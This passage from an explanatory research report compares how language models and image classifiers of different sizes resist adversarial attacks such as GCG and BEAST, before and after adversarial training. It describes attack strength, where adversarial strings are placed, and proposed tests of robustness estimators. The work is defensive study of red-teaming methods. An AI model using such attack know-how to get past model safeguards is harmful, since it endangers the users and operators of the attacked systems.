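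Unlike the image benchmarks, Howe and colleagues' experiment tested the same models throughout adversarial training. In each round of the 2025 version, they attacked the current model with GCG, added 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They strengthened the attack from 8 to 64 steps during training, because a fixed attack would soon have stopped succeeding. Five rounds cut attack success rates from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought them below 5% for models of every size.

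The 2025 version makes weaker claims about the benefits of size. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it, and all sizes improved at similar rates. If training cut every attack success rate to a fifth, models that started at 90% and 60% would end at 18% and 12%. Their order and ratio would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 30 points to 6. In Qwen2.5, a second model family, the sizes differed less throughout.

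This is encouraging for ranking undefended models, but it concerns only the general advantage of large models over small ones. Howe and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between success rates before and after training. The trend is clearer after training, which suggests that some differences between the undefended models were accidental and disappeared. One example may be the reversal described earlier, in which GCG succeeded more often against a large Pythia spam classifier than against a much smaller one. A ranking based on that result would favour the smaller model, but larger models tend to be more robust after adversarial training. As with the image classifiers, a general measure of quality may predict defended robustness better than one attack on the undefended model.

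The ranking also depends on how much adversarial training each model gets. Larger models need fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round takes more computation. In the 2024 version, a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than a model with 44.7 million after four, and took slightly less computation to train. A developer with a fixed amount of computation might therefore prefer the smaller model, even if the larger one is more robust after the same number of rounds.

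### Changing the attack after the defence

A ranking that holds for the attack used in training may not hold for others. After training against GCG, models of all sizes also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, roughly in proportion to how well they resisted GCG. When the attacker inserted the adversarial string 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness, but smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Models of every size failed against strings at the beginning, as mentioned in the opening section, although Howe and colleagues ran this compute-intensive test with only one seed.

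The two versions of the study disagree about whether large or small models benefit more from training on random tokens when they are tested with GCG. In the 2024 version, GCG's success rate fell below 25% within four rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters, but stayed near 70% or higher for smaller models. In the 2025 version, it fell from above 95% to below 75% for the smaller models, and the larger ones improved little. The 2024 test used ten steps of GCG, while the later version often used 128, so the strength of the attack may explain the difference. If so, the same defence can favour large or small models depending on how strong the attack is.

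### Variability remains untested

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have estimated robustness from the variability of attack outcomes on undefended models, then applied a defence to those models and checked whether the estimates predicted the result. The image benchmarks and the Pythia study compare average accuracy or average success, and do not report how θ varies between inputs, how success grows with repeated attempts, or how often random noise causes an error on each image. An estimator based on these quantities could therefore give higher or lower correlations than those above.

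Wu and colleagues provide the closest figure. They ranked their adversarially trained networks by accuracy on images with strong Gaussian noise, and this ranking correlated at 0.961 with the ranking by accuracy under PGD at 8/255. But they made both measurements after adversarial training, and weak designs would do badly on both. Accuracy on images with altered contrast correlated at −0.574 with accuracy under PGD, so the relation does not hold for every disturbance.

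A proper test on images could use existing networks. Wu and colleagues have released the weights of their adversarially trained networks, and Jung and colleagues used weights that were already available for the undefended ones. A tester could take 100 of the better designs, measure how often random noise causes errors on each image, and compare the resulting ranking of designs with their ranking by accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. Noise leaves most of an undefended network's accuracy intact, so saturation should be less of a problem. With 100 designs, two unrelated rankings would give a ρ outside −0.2 to 0.2 only about 5% of the time. To be useful, the estimate would have to predict robustness better than clean accuracy, which takes even less computation to measure.

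The benchmark networks are all convolutional, so a second test would need other designs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares 36 adversarially trained architectures, including vision transformers, with normally trained counterparts. It finds that adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained models fool other models more often than those made on the normally trained ones. The planned release of the trained models would also let others compare rankings.

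For language models, a test would need several base models of similar size, each adversarially trained in the same way with several seeds. The tester would have to record the outcome for each input to see whether the inputs that were easiest to attack before adversarial training are still the first to fail afterwards.
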